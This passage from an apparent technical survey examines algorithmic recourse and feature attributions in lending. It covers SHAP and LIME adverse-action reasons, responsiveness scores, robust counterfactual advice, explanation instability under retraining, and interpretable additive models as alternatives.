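The impossibility theorem uses straight-line distance, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it to hold for many other distances. For Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in all features, the proof carries over directly if the model depends on one feature and people can change that feature freely. Leofante and Potyka point out that their disc argument also works for the shapes that replace discs under Manhattan distance and Chebyshev distance (the largest change in any one feature).

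The positive results depend more on how distance is measured. Suppose a bank requires income and savings to total at least 100. An applicant who is 10 short can split the increase between the two in any way, and every split has the same Manhattan distance. The nearest approved point is therefore not unique, even though the approval region is convex. Advising everyone to split the increase evenly keeps the advice continuous here, but someone has to choose that rule because minimizing the distance doesn't determine it.

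Under causal constraints, people can't set their features directly but take actions that affect several of them. For example, a new job might change both income and debt. Fokkema and colleagues say that their definition of recourse can express such constraints, and that the theorem then applies to many causal models but not all. They leave open the exact condition for people who can change several features together, because there are infinitely many directions of change instead of two per feature.

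Later work on "robust recourse" mostly addresses different questions. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for advice that still works when the model changes or the person follows it imprecisely, as well as when the input changes. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines how advice can become invalid because many applicants follow it and the lender then refits the model.

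*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves a separate impossibility result. Sometimes no single action works under every causal graph that fits the data. For example, suppose a model uses only savings, which applicants can change only through their income. If the data fit both a graph in which income affects savings and one in which it doesn't, no action works under both. This conflict arises for a single applicant, so it doesn't depend on requiring similar advice for similar people.

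## Can refused applicants use the reasons that SHAP and LIME give?

Refused applicants often can't use the reasons that SHAP and LIME give to get a loan. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, built lists of reasons from SHAP values for nine credit models. Depending on the model, between 27% and 100% of the lists contained no feature that the applicant could change by itself to reverse the refusal. The share was higher with LIME for seven of the nine models.

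The lists are modelled on lenders' practice. A lender with a complex model computes an attribution for the refused applicant and puts the features with the largest attributions, usually no more than four, in a letter as the reasons for the refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2022) proposed choosing the reasons with an existing method, Baseline Shapley. The method fills in missing features with the values of a single approved applicant, so each payoff needs only one evaluation of the model.

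### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule that implements it. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Telling applicants that they missed the passing score isn't enough.

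The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds some detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.
- The rule sets no number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
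- The lender may choose its own method of selecting reasons, within limits. For example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

These duties still apply in late 2026, although the CFPB has dropped some of its guidance. In 2022 it issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision, but it withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). An amended version of the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendment removes the "effects test", or disparate impact, which concerns lending policies that are discriminatory in effect, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it left the notice requirements in place.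 From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in a case where a mobile operator had refused a customer in Austria a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the Court held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but the company need not describe every step of the calculation. Cheon and colleagues add that Article 86 of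 the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation in "high-risk" areas, which include credit scoring.

None of these rules requires a lender to show applicants how they could get the loan. If a short credit history was a principal reason for the refusal, an American lender has to disclose it, even though the applicant can do nothing about it except wait. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notices are partly meant to help people improve their applications. But the notices are also meant to discourage discrimination and help people find errors in their records, and a reason the applicant can't change may serve both purposes.

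Being free to choose a method also gives lenders some choice of reasons. The official interpretation lets them compare a refused applicant with either the average applicant or people who barely pass. The refused applicant from the loan model has an income of 40 and a debt of 20. Compared with the average applicant, this person lost 5 points for income and 8 for debt, so debt is the main reason. If people who barely pass earn 58 and owe 18 on average, then compared with them the same person lost 9 points for income and 2 for debt, so income is the main reason.

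In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found the same effect in a simulation with boosted trees. One applicant had a recent, seriously overdue debt and was using 53% of the available credit. The overdue debt was the largest reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Heavy use of credit became the largest reason when the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed but had more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

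### Counting the changes that work

Cheon and colleagues propose selecting features by a responsiveness score instead. Let Rⱼ(x) be the set of inputs that a person can reach by changing feature j alone. The score is the share of these inputs that the model accepts:

μⱼ(x) = (number of accepted inputs in Rⱼ(x)) / (number of inputs in Rⱼ(x))

The set is limited to what people can do. For example, people can't choose to change their age, and the number of late payments has to be a whole number. The set also includes side effects, so adding two years of account history makes the applicant two years older.

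Suppose the refused loan applicant can pay off debt in steps of 5, and can raise income in steps of 5 up to 70. The possible debts are 15, 10, 5 and 0, which give scores of 35, 40, 45 and 50. Three of the four reach the pass mark of 40, so the responsiveness score of debt is 0.75. The possible incomes run from 45 to 70, and three of the six (60, 65 and 70) are enough, so the responsiveness score of income is 0.5. The letter would list both features, with debt first.

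The order depends on the limits. If income could rise to 140, then 17 of its 20 possible values would be enough, so income would score 0.85 and come first. The score measures the share of permitted values that would be enough, not how hard the change is, though Cheon and colleagues suggest including that difficulty where a lender knows it.

When features take a limited number of values, a solver can list every reachable input. For continuous features, the lender draws reachable inputs at random and estimates the share that the model accepts. If the model accepts none of 500 random inputs, the true share is very likely below about 1%.

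Some people have a score of zero for every feature. Either they would have to change several features together, or no permitted change would help. In one example from Cheon and colleagues, the model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000, who make up a quarter of the people in the data, so saving more would not help anyone aged 60 or over.

SHAP nevertheless gives savings as a reason for refusing someone over 60 with low savings. Fixing either feature at this applicant's value lowers the expected output from ¼ to 0, and fixing the other one then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −⅛. Savings therefore looks as important as age, even though saving more would not get this person a loan.

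### How often the listed reasons work

Cheon and colleagues tested this on three public datasets: 5,842 people from FICO's home-equity data, 1,000 from a German credit dataset and 120,268 from the Give Me Some Credit competition. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a random forest. They divided continuous features into bands to enumerate every reachable input. Each list contained the four features with the largest attributions. The table gives percentages of refused applicants.

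| Data and model | No permitted change helps | One feature is enough | SHAP lists such a feature | LIME lists such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 53.1 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| Home equity, random forest | 31.3 | 31.7 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| German, boosted trees | 11.8 | 68.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
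| German, random forest | 28.6 | 48.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 11.5 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 93.2 | 73.2 | 43.5 |

With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 22% of refused applicants could not get approval by any permitted change, and another 37% would have to change several features together. No list of single features could have helped either group, so this part of the failure is not due to SHAP or LIME. For the other 41%, changing one feature was enough. SHAP's list included such a feature for just over half of them, and LIME's for fewer than a fifth.

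On the German data, SHAP and LIME almost always missed the useful features. Cheon and colleagues treat only 9 of its 36 features as changeable, and neither method accounts for this. Leaving the unchangeable features out of the SHAP lists raised the share of lists with a useful feature from 0% to 34.9% for logistic regression. On the home-equity data, the same step raised it only from 22.7% to 29.7%, so many of the changeable features with large attributions were not useful either. But the German results look worse than they should, because the study treats the size and length of the loan as fixed, even though an applicant could ask for a smaller loan.

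Cheon and colleagues trained boosted trees on Give Me Some Credit with the continuous features unchanged. The model refused 23,459 people. Credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, appeared in 32.3% of the SHAP lists, or about 7,600. Changing it alone could reverse the refusal in only 10.7% of those cases, or about 800.

Even when changing a feature could get an applicant the loan, the applicant could easily change it by the wrong amount. One person who used 99% of their credit would get the loan by cutting this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to 55%. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists, and changing it could get the applicant the loan in 20.6% of those cases. Sometimes income had to fall. One applicant who earned 4,100 a month could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

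Cheon and colleagues then looked for features that also keep working when changed beyond some threshold, and that work in the direction most people would expect. For both SHAP and LIME, fewer than 7% of the lists had any such feature, and no list consisted entirely of them.

These percentages depend on how the study spread its random inputs. Its limits let utilisation rise to 50,708 times the available credit, and 500 values spread evenly over that range would almost never include one below 1. The 99% figure for one person suggests that Cheon and colleagues sampled more finely, but if they didn't do so for everyone, the 10.7% is too low. The odd responses to income are also a fault of the model rather than of SHAP. Nair and colleagues list monotonicity as a desirable property of a credit model, and a lender can train boosted trees so that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

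Lists based on responsiveness scores necessarily contained only useful features in every test, because the score selects for them. Cheon and colleagues suggest using the scores in place of SHAP and LIME, and withholding explanations from people whom no change would help. An American lender that did only this would probably break the notice rule, because it would omit principal reasons that nobody can change and give some people no reasons. The lender could avoid this problem by sending a letter that lists the reasons for the refusal and, separately, the changes that could reverse it.

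### Advice with amounts

Even a list of responsive features leaves out how much to change and in which direction. Counterfactual explanations supply both. Three papers set out the main versions, and the loan model shows what each one adds:

- Wachter and colleagues (2017) look for the nearest input that gets the desired decision. For the refused applicant, that is an income of 44 and a debt of 12.
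- Ustun and colleagues (2019) allow only changes that the person can make. If the applicant can't earn more, the advice is to reduce debt to 10.
- Karimi and colleagues (2021) take into account how an action affects other features. Suppose the applicant uses half of any extra income to pay off debt. Earning 10 more then also reduces debt by 5, which is enough for a score of 40. Advice that treated income separately would ask for 20 more.

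Such advice can combine several features, so it could also help the 37% in the home-equity data who need to change more than one. But it requires knowing more about the applicant. Cheon and colleagues warn that causal assumptions are hard to check for an individual.

It can also go out of date. People need time to follow advice, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. An applicant who reaches an income of 44 and a debt of 12 scores exactly 40, with nothing to spare. If the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the score becomes 39.56 and the bank refuses again. The closer the advice stays to the person's starting point, the more likely this is. (Retraining can also change the reasons for a refusal, even if the decision stays the same.)

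Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, show how a lender can guarantee that its advice still holds after small updates to its model. The lender sets an interval within which each model parameter might move. The lender then calculates the lowest score that any model within those intervals could give an applicant who follows the advice. If that score is high enough for approval, the advice holds for every update within the intervals. If not, the lender looks for an input further inside the accepted region.

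Suppose all three numbers in the loan model could move by up to 0.02. The lowest possible score for the advised input is then

29.98 + 0.48 · 44 − 1.02 · 12 = 38.86

which is too low. If the applicant pays off another 1,200 dollars, the lowest possible score rises to 40.08, and the advice is safe.

For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues find the lowest score with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. The range they compute can be wider than the true one, so the method may reject safe advice. They compared their algorithms with seven existing methods. Among the methods designed to withstand updates, one of theirs found the advice that required the smallest changes. Another of their algorithms, which picks from nearby examples in the data, gave advice that was always robust.

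The guarantee holds only if the new model has the same form as the old one and its parameters stay within the intervals. New data can move the parameters outside them, and a newly grown set of boosted trees has no parameters that match the old ones. A simpler protection is for the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### Recourse and accuracy

Fokkema and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that recourse can make a lender's decisions less accurate even when it gets applicants approved. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people who each have a 20% chance of repaying. About 20 of these refusals are mistakes, because those people would have repaid. If all 100 follow the bank's advice and move just across the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50%, the bank lends to all of them and about 50 default. The bank then makes about 50 mistakes instead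 of 20.

That is the favourable case, in which the changes make people more likely to repay. If the changes affect only the model's prediction, people's chance of repaying stays at 20% and about 80 of them default.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that mistakes increase in both cases. They assume that the model makes as few mistakes as possible without recourse, that refusing a good payer counts as much as lending to a defaulter, and that people stop at the boundary because larger changes take more effort. A second theorem assumes only that the model is reasonably accurate and, for the favourable case, that the chance of repaying at the boundary is close to 50%.

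In a simulation with two overlapping groups, recourse raised the error rate from about 12% to 31% even in the favourable case. On census data, recourse advice from Wachter and colleagues' method raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30% but lowered that of boosted trees from 15% to 5%. For real data, Fokkema and colleagues had to use another model to estimate people's outcomes with altered features, because nobody can observe those outcomes.

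Advice that takes people well past the boundary might avoid the problem, but Fokkema and colleagues argue that existing methods would do this only by luck, because they don't aim to raise the chance of repaying. The safety margin of Jiang and colleagues might also help, if moving further into the accepted region makes people more likely to repay.

More mistakes also don't have to mean a worse result for the bank. Suppose it gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. Refusing the 100 people earns it nothing. Lending to them after a real improvement also earns nothing on average, since 50 repay and 50 default. The error rate rises because it measures the bank against a lender that knows in advance who will repay, and there are now 50 good payers to identify instead of 20. This reply doesn't help the people who default, and it fails if the improvement is only apparent, because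 only 20 then repay and the bank loses 60.

A bank that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its pass mark. In the loan model, if everyone can gain up to 10 points, a bank with a pass mark of 50 lends to the same people as it would with a pass mark of 40 and no recourse. If their improvement is real, they default less often. Otherwise, the bank's accuracy is unchanged and the applicants' effort has gained them nothing.

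Fokkema and colleagues don't think such exceptions are enough to justify recourse, because they want it to be beneficial nearly all the time before lenders adopt it widely. That is a demanding standard, and the case against recourse is much stronger where applicants can change their features without becoming more likely to repay. They mention contestability as an alternative, in which people can dispute whether a decision was right by common-sense, moral or legal standards. An applicant can use an accurate reason to contest a decision even if the reason concerns something they can't change.

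## Does the explanation survive retraining the model?

An explanation often fails to survive retraining when two features carry nearly the same information, because the new model may rely on the other one. Suppose the bank records every applicant's income twice, once from a tax return and once from payslips, and the two figures almost always match. One training run produces

score = 30 + 0.5 · tax-return income − 1 · debt

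and the next produces the same formula with payslip income instead. The two models give almost everyone the same score. For the refused applicant, who earns 10 less than average, the first model's SHAP values are −5 for tax-return income and 0 for payslip income. The second model's values are 0 and −5. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, yet they give different reasons. (Nothing about the applicant has changed, so this is a separate problem from robustness to small input changes.)

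The Rashomon set contains all the models that fit the data about equally well, meaning those whose error is at most a small tolerance ε above the lowest possible error. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Correlation makes this set wide. Let the target be a + b plus noise with variance 1, where a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Shifting an amount δ of weight from b to a gives the model (1 + δ)a + (1 − δ)b, whose mean squared error is

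1 + 2δ²(1 − ρ)

If the features are uncorrelated, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 raise the error from 1 to 1.5. If their correlation ρ is 0.99, those weights raise it only to 1.005, and weights of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same error. Even weights of 2.5 and −0.5 raise it only to 1.045, although the sign of b's weight has flipped. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such opposite signs in models with nearly identical accuracy. They conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

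A stricter accuracy requirement may not make attributions more consistent between models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attribution maps from near-optimal networks, using the gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. Networks with different random starting weights often had markedly different attributions. On image datasets, the choice of ε, which sets how close to optimal a network must be, made little difference to how well the maps agreed.

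### No single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

- It agrees with every model in the set, meaning that it never puts a feature above one with a larger attribution in that model.
- It stays the same whichever of the models you look at.
- It ranks every pair of features, without ties.

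(They call the third property "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

The theorem assumes that for some pair of features, j and k, one model in the set gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger one. A ranking that orders every pair and is the same for all models must put either j or k first, so it disagrees with one of these two models.

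The assumption holds whenever features j and k are interchangeable in the data. If an accurate model gives them unequal attributions, swapping the two inputs produces an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed.

Caraker and colleagues describe the proof as deliberately simple. When they compare it with Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, they concede that a fixed ranking trivially can't agree with models that disagree with each other. Their definition of agreement is stricter than the one above, because it requires the ranking to put j above k whenever a model does. Under that definition, the first two properties contradict each other even without the third. Under the looser definition, a ranking can avoid the contradiction by ordering only the pairs on which all the accurate models agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposed consensus rankings of this kind.

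The theorem concerns global importance, which Caraker and colleagues measure as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many cases. The same proof applies to a single applicant if two accurate models rank that person's reasons differently. In a simulation with 25 boosted-tree models and five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, the top reason depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants.

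Rankings for individuals can be more stable on average than global ones, contrary to Caraker and colleagues' further claim that they are at least as unstable. For example, two features might have similar average importance because each is clearly more important than the other for half of the applicants. Retraining could then easily flip the global order while leaving every individual's order unchanged.

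The ranking of correlated features is unstable across retrained models only if the features are also about equally important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a dataset of breast tumours with 30 features. Perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, switched order 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, switched order 2% of the time. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, no pair was unstable, although the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

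### How much boosted trees favour one feature

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Caraker and colleagues propose that when two features are correlated, the one that the first tree uses keeps an advantage. In their model of this process, the first feature absorbs all the signal that the two share, which leaves the other with a share 1 − ρ² of its variance. The trees then use the two features in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ². If importance is proportional to how often the trees split on a feature, then

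importance of the first feature / importance of the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The derivation also assumes that the trees are shallow, the learning rate is small, and each tree's choice of feature is roughly independent of earlier choices. Caraker and colleagues verified the algebra with the proof checker Lean, but that doesn't show that real trees meet the assumptions. When they counted splits in trained models, the ratios were much smaller.

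| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

Caraker and colleagues therefore correct the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that one tree captures. A single split reduces a feature to two values, which preserves at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. With this α, the corrected ratio at ρ = 0.9 is 2.1, close to the measured 1.99. There is no such derivation for deeper trees. Fitting the results for depth 3 requires α = 0.30, and no α fits depth 10 well. They treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

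It is also unclear why the first feature should keep its advantage. If the target is a + b and the first tree removes part of a's contribution, the remaining error is more closely related to b than to a, so one would expect the next tree to use b. The evidence for the advantage is experimental. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the same three researchers found that importance became more concentrated on one feature as they added trees to a single model, but not when they spread the same number of trees over independent models.

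They also used rank correlation to measure how well rankings from repeated runs agreed. When the features were correlated at ρ = 0.9, one huge model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. The huge model also scored lower when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 compared with 0.972), so correlation between features can't be the only cause of the lower agreement.

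### A survey of 77 datasets

To see how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 and counted a pair as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets (68%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

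The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, not the share of rankings that are unreliable. Large datasets have many pairs, and the two features in an unstable pair may be so unimportant that nobody cares about their order.

The true share of unstable datasets could be higher or lower than 68%. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% meets the criterion only 32% of the time. (They also give this figure as 60%, which applies to a true rate of 15%.) But chance can also inflate the share. A pair with a true rate of 5% meets the criterion 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 30 independent pairs of this kind has a 90% chance of counting as unstable.

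A new seed changes a model only if the training involves randomness. In the survey, each tree used a random 80% of the rows and a random 80% of the features. When Caraker and colleagues turned off both kinds of sampling, XGBoost gave the same ranking for all 50 seeds. New data can still change the ranking. Training each model on a different 80% of the tumour data, with no other randomness, made 45 of the 435 pairs unstable. XGBoost's own sampling alone made 67 unstable.

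Explanations were less stable for small neural networks than for boosted trees. On the tumour data, 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 networks. Only 11% were unstable when a single network was explained 20 times with different baseline samples, so noise in Kernel SHAP accounts for little of the instability.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance over them. Accidents of individual training runs then tend to cancel out. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from run to run. To get the order right 95% of the time, one needs about

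M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models. By this formula, 25 models are enough if the gap is at least a third of σ.

For perimeter and area in the tumour data, the gap is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires 120 models. With averages of 25 models, these two features still had a flip rate of 29.8%. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but there were only 50 to choose from, so presumably every average used the same ones. Caraker and colleagues based their statement that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1% on artificial data. In another of their tests on artificial data, averaging lowered the rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. On credit card data from Taiwan, one pair of monthly bills still had a flip rate of 16%.

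If two features are equally important, averaging their importance scores over more models brings the averages closer together, but which one ranks higher is still a matter of chance. The ranking becomes stable only if it reports such features as tied. Caraker and colleagues test for ties by dividing the average difference between two features by its standard error, and they treat a result below 1.96 as a tie. For a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter, a tie is the right answer, because the data give no reason to rank one feature above the other.

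In the companion paper, Caraker and colleagues compared simple averaging over seeds with a more elaborate procedure that also varies the training settings and picks models that use different features. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, both raised the agreement between repeated runs from 0.958 to about 0.98. On the tumour data, the elaborate procedure raised it from 0.376 to 0.925, and simple averaging reached about 0.86.

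A more basic problem with averaging is that the result no longer explains the one model in use. In the bank's case, averaging the two models' SHAP values gives −2.5 each for tax-return income and payslip income. But if the bank uses the first model, correcting an error in the payslip figure would not change the applicant's score. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal letter could name two tied features as joint reasons, but this satisfies the American notice rule only if the model in use relies on both. They accept that a model's own attributions are the right ones for debugging it, and advise adding a warning that their order is unstable.

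A lender could avoid the mismatch by also making its decisions with the average of the 25 models. Shapley's formula is linear in the payoffs, so averaging the models' SHAP values gives exactly the SHAP values of the averaged score, if all the models use the same baseline. This works for signed SHAP values, but not for the absolute values that go into global importance. The explanation would be steadier and still faithful, but the lender would have to run and maintain 25 models instead of one.

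### Models of different types

Retraining can also mean switching to another kind of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three random seeds each. The tree-based models' average accuracies ranged from 81.8% to 82.7%, and the logistic regression averaged 79.2%. Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, 68.3% of the total, and compared SHAP values between pairs of models, making 93,510 comparisons.

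The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons, and the two models had different sets of top three features in 76.8%. For people in the COMPAS data whom both models rated at high risk of reoffending, the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for the logistic regression. On census data, sex was among the top features for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so the result of an audit for sex discrimination could depend on which model the auditor examined.

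"Matching predictions" means only that the models predicted the same class. One model may give a person a 51% probability of reoffending and another 95%, so we shouldn't expect their attributions to match. Part of the gap may also come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. With LIME, which treats all models alike, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, but LIME's linear fits could hide real differences.

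Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model rather than to chance in training, and considers a second experiment the strongest evidence for this. When trained on identical data, two XGBoost models with different seeds gave perfectly matching attributions, while the attributions from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. But the study used default settings, under which XGBoost samples neither rows nor features, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. The experiment therefore can't show that chance in training is unimportant.

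Results for neural networks suggest that chance in training strongly affects feature attributions. Attributions from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly higher than the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model.

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that tree-based and linear models must disagree if and only if the true relationship contains an interaction. The "only if" part is wrong, because curvature alone can make them disagree. For example, the target x₁² + x₂ has no interaction, but a tree can follow the curve and a linear model can't, so their attributions differ.

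A lender that has trained several models can at least check whether their explanations for a particular applicant agree. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The two cut-offs come from the same datasets as these percentages, so they may work less well on other data.

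## Do native attributions avoid these problems?

Native attributions avoid estimation error because they are the terms the model adds up. The conflict between recourse and robustness still applies, and retraining the model can change the attributions. Their usefulness also depends on what the terms stand for. Anyone can check a curve for income, but a term for a concept inside a language model comes from billions of calculations that nobody can follow.

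### The case for replacing black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that is a separate model can't match the original everywhere, or it could replace the original. It can also make similar predictions in a different way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

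This objection is stronger against such stand-in models than against SHAP. An exact SHAP value correctly describes a particular average and isn't meant to imitate the model's other outputs, but people may mistake it for something else, such as a slope.

Rudin also argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a machine-learned list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Entrants in a 2018 credit-scoring competition were asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead, which won a prize and, by her account,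 was no less accurate than the black boxes.

She expects such results because the Rashomon set is often large, so at least one of its models is probably simple. This doesn't guarantee a simple and accurate model for any particular dataset.

Rudin suggests a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version that would require companies to prove that no such alternative exists, and predicts that it would nearly end the use of black boxes for these decisions.

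The case is weaker for raw inputs such as pixels, which mean nothing individually. Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define for images. Her group built a network that compares patches of a photograph with patches it learned from training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. These similarities are native terms, and the network was about as accurate as the black box it came from. But ordinary network layers still compute the similarities.

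The argument is also of little use to people who can't choose the model, such as outside auditors or a vendor's customers, because they have to explain the model that exists. An interpretable model can also be kept secret. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could interpret it if the company published it.

### How much accuracy do additive models lose?

On some tabular data, the loss is close to zero. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey. They measured each model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who didn't.

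| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8432 |
| TabICL | 0.8440 |

TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new one without further training. It took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, compared with a tenth of a second for the Explainable Boosting Machine. Even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best result, so complex models offered little improvement on this survey.

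The accuracy gap is larger on other datasets, such as the forest-cover data, where an additive model trailed a neural network by eight percentage points. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on 51 datasets. Tabular foundation models take the top eight places, and the best linear model has an average rank of 31. The ranking includes no nonlinear additive models, which would probably do better than linear ones. It also doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are.

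*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but compared them only with each other. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities, but no method consistently led at classification. The paper cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) proposes an interpretable neural network. In the paper's own tests, the network matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind it on three.

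A native term can be exact and still unreadable. *BAM* argues that the surfaces Explainable Boosting Machines learn for pairs of features are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. The paper's model restricts each surface to a single lopsided bell shape. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

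Readable terms also let people edit a model, though other ways of correcting it may work just as well. With a single threshold, the heart-attack model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues had a detection rate that was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting every term that involved sex narrowed the gap only to 4.3 points, because other features carry some of the same information. Also adjusting the intercept for each sex reduced it to 1.0 points. But giving XGBoost a separate threshold for each sex, which doesn't require readable terms, reduced its gap to 1.1 points.

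A company can measure the loss of accuracy by training both kinds of model on its own data, as Rudin's weaker rule would require.

### Concept bottlenecks

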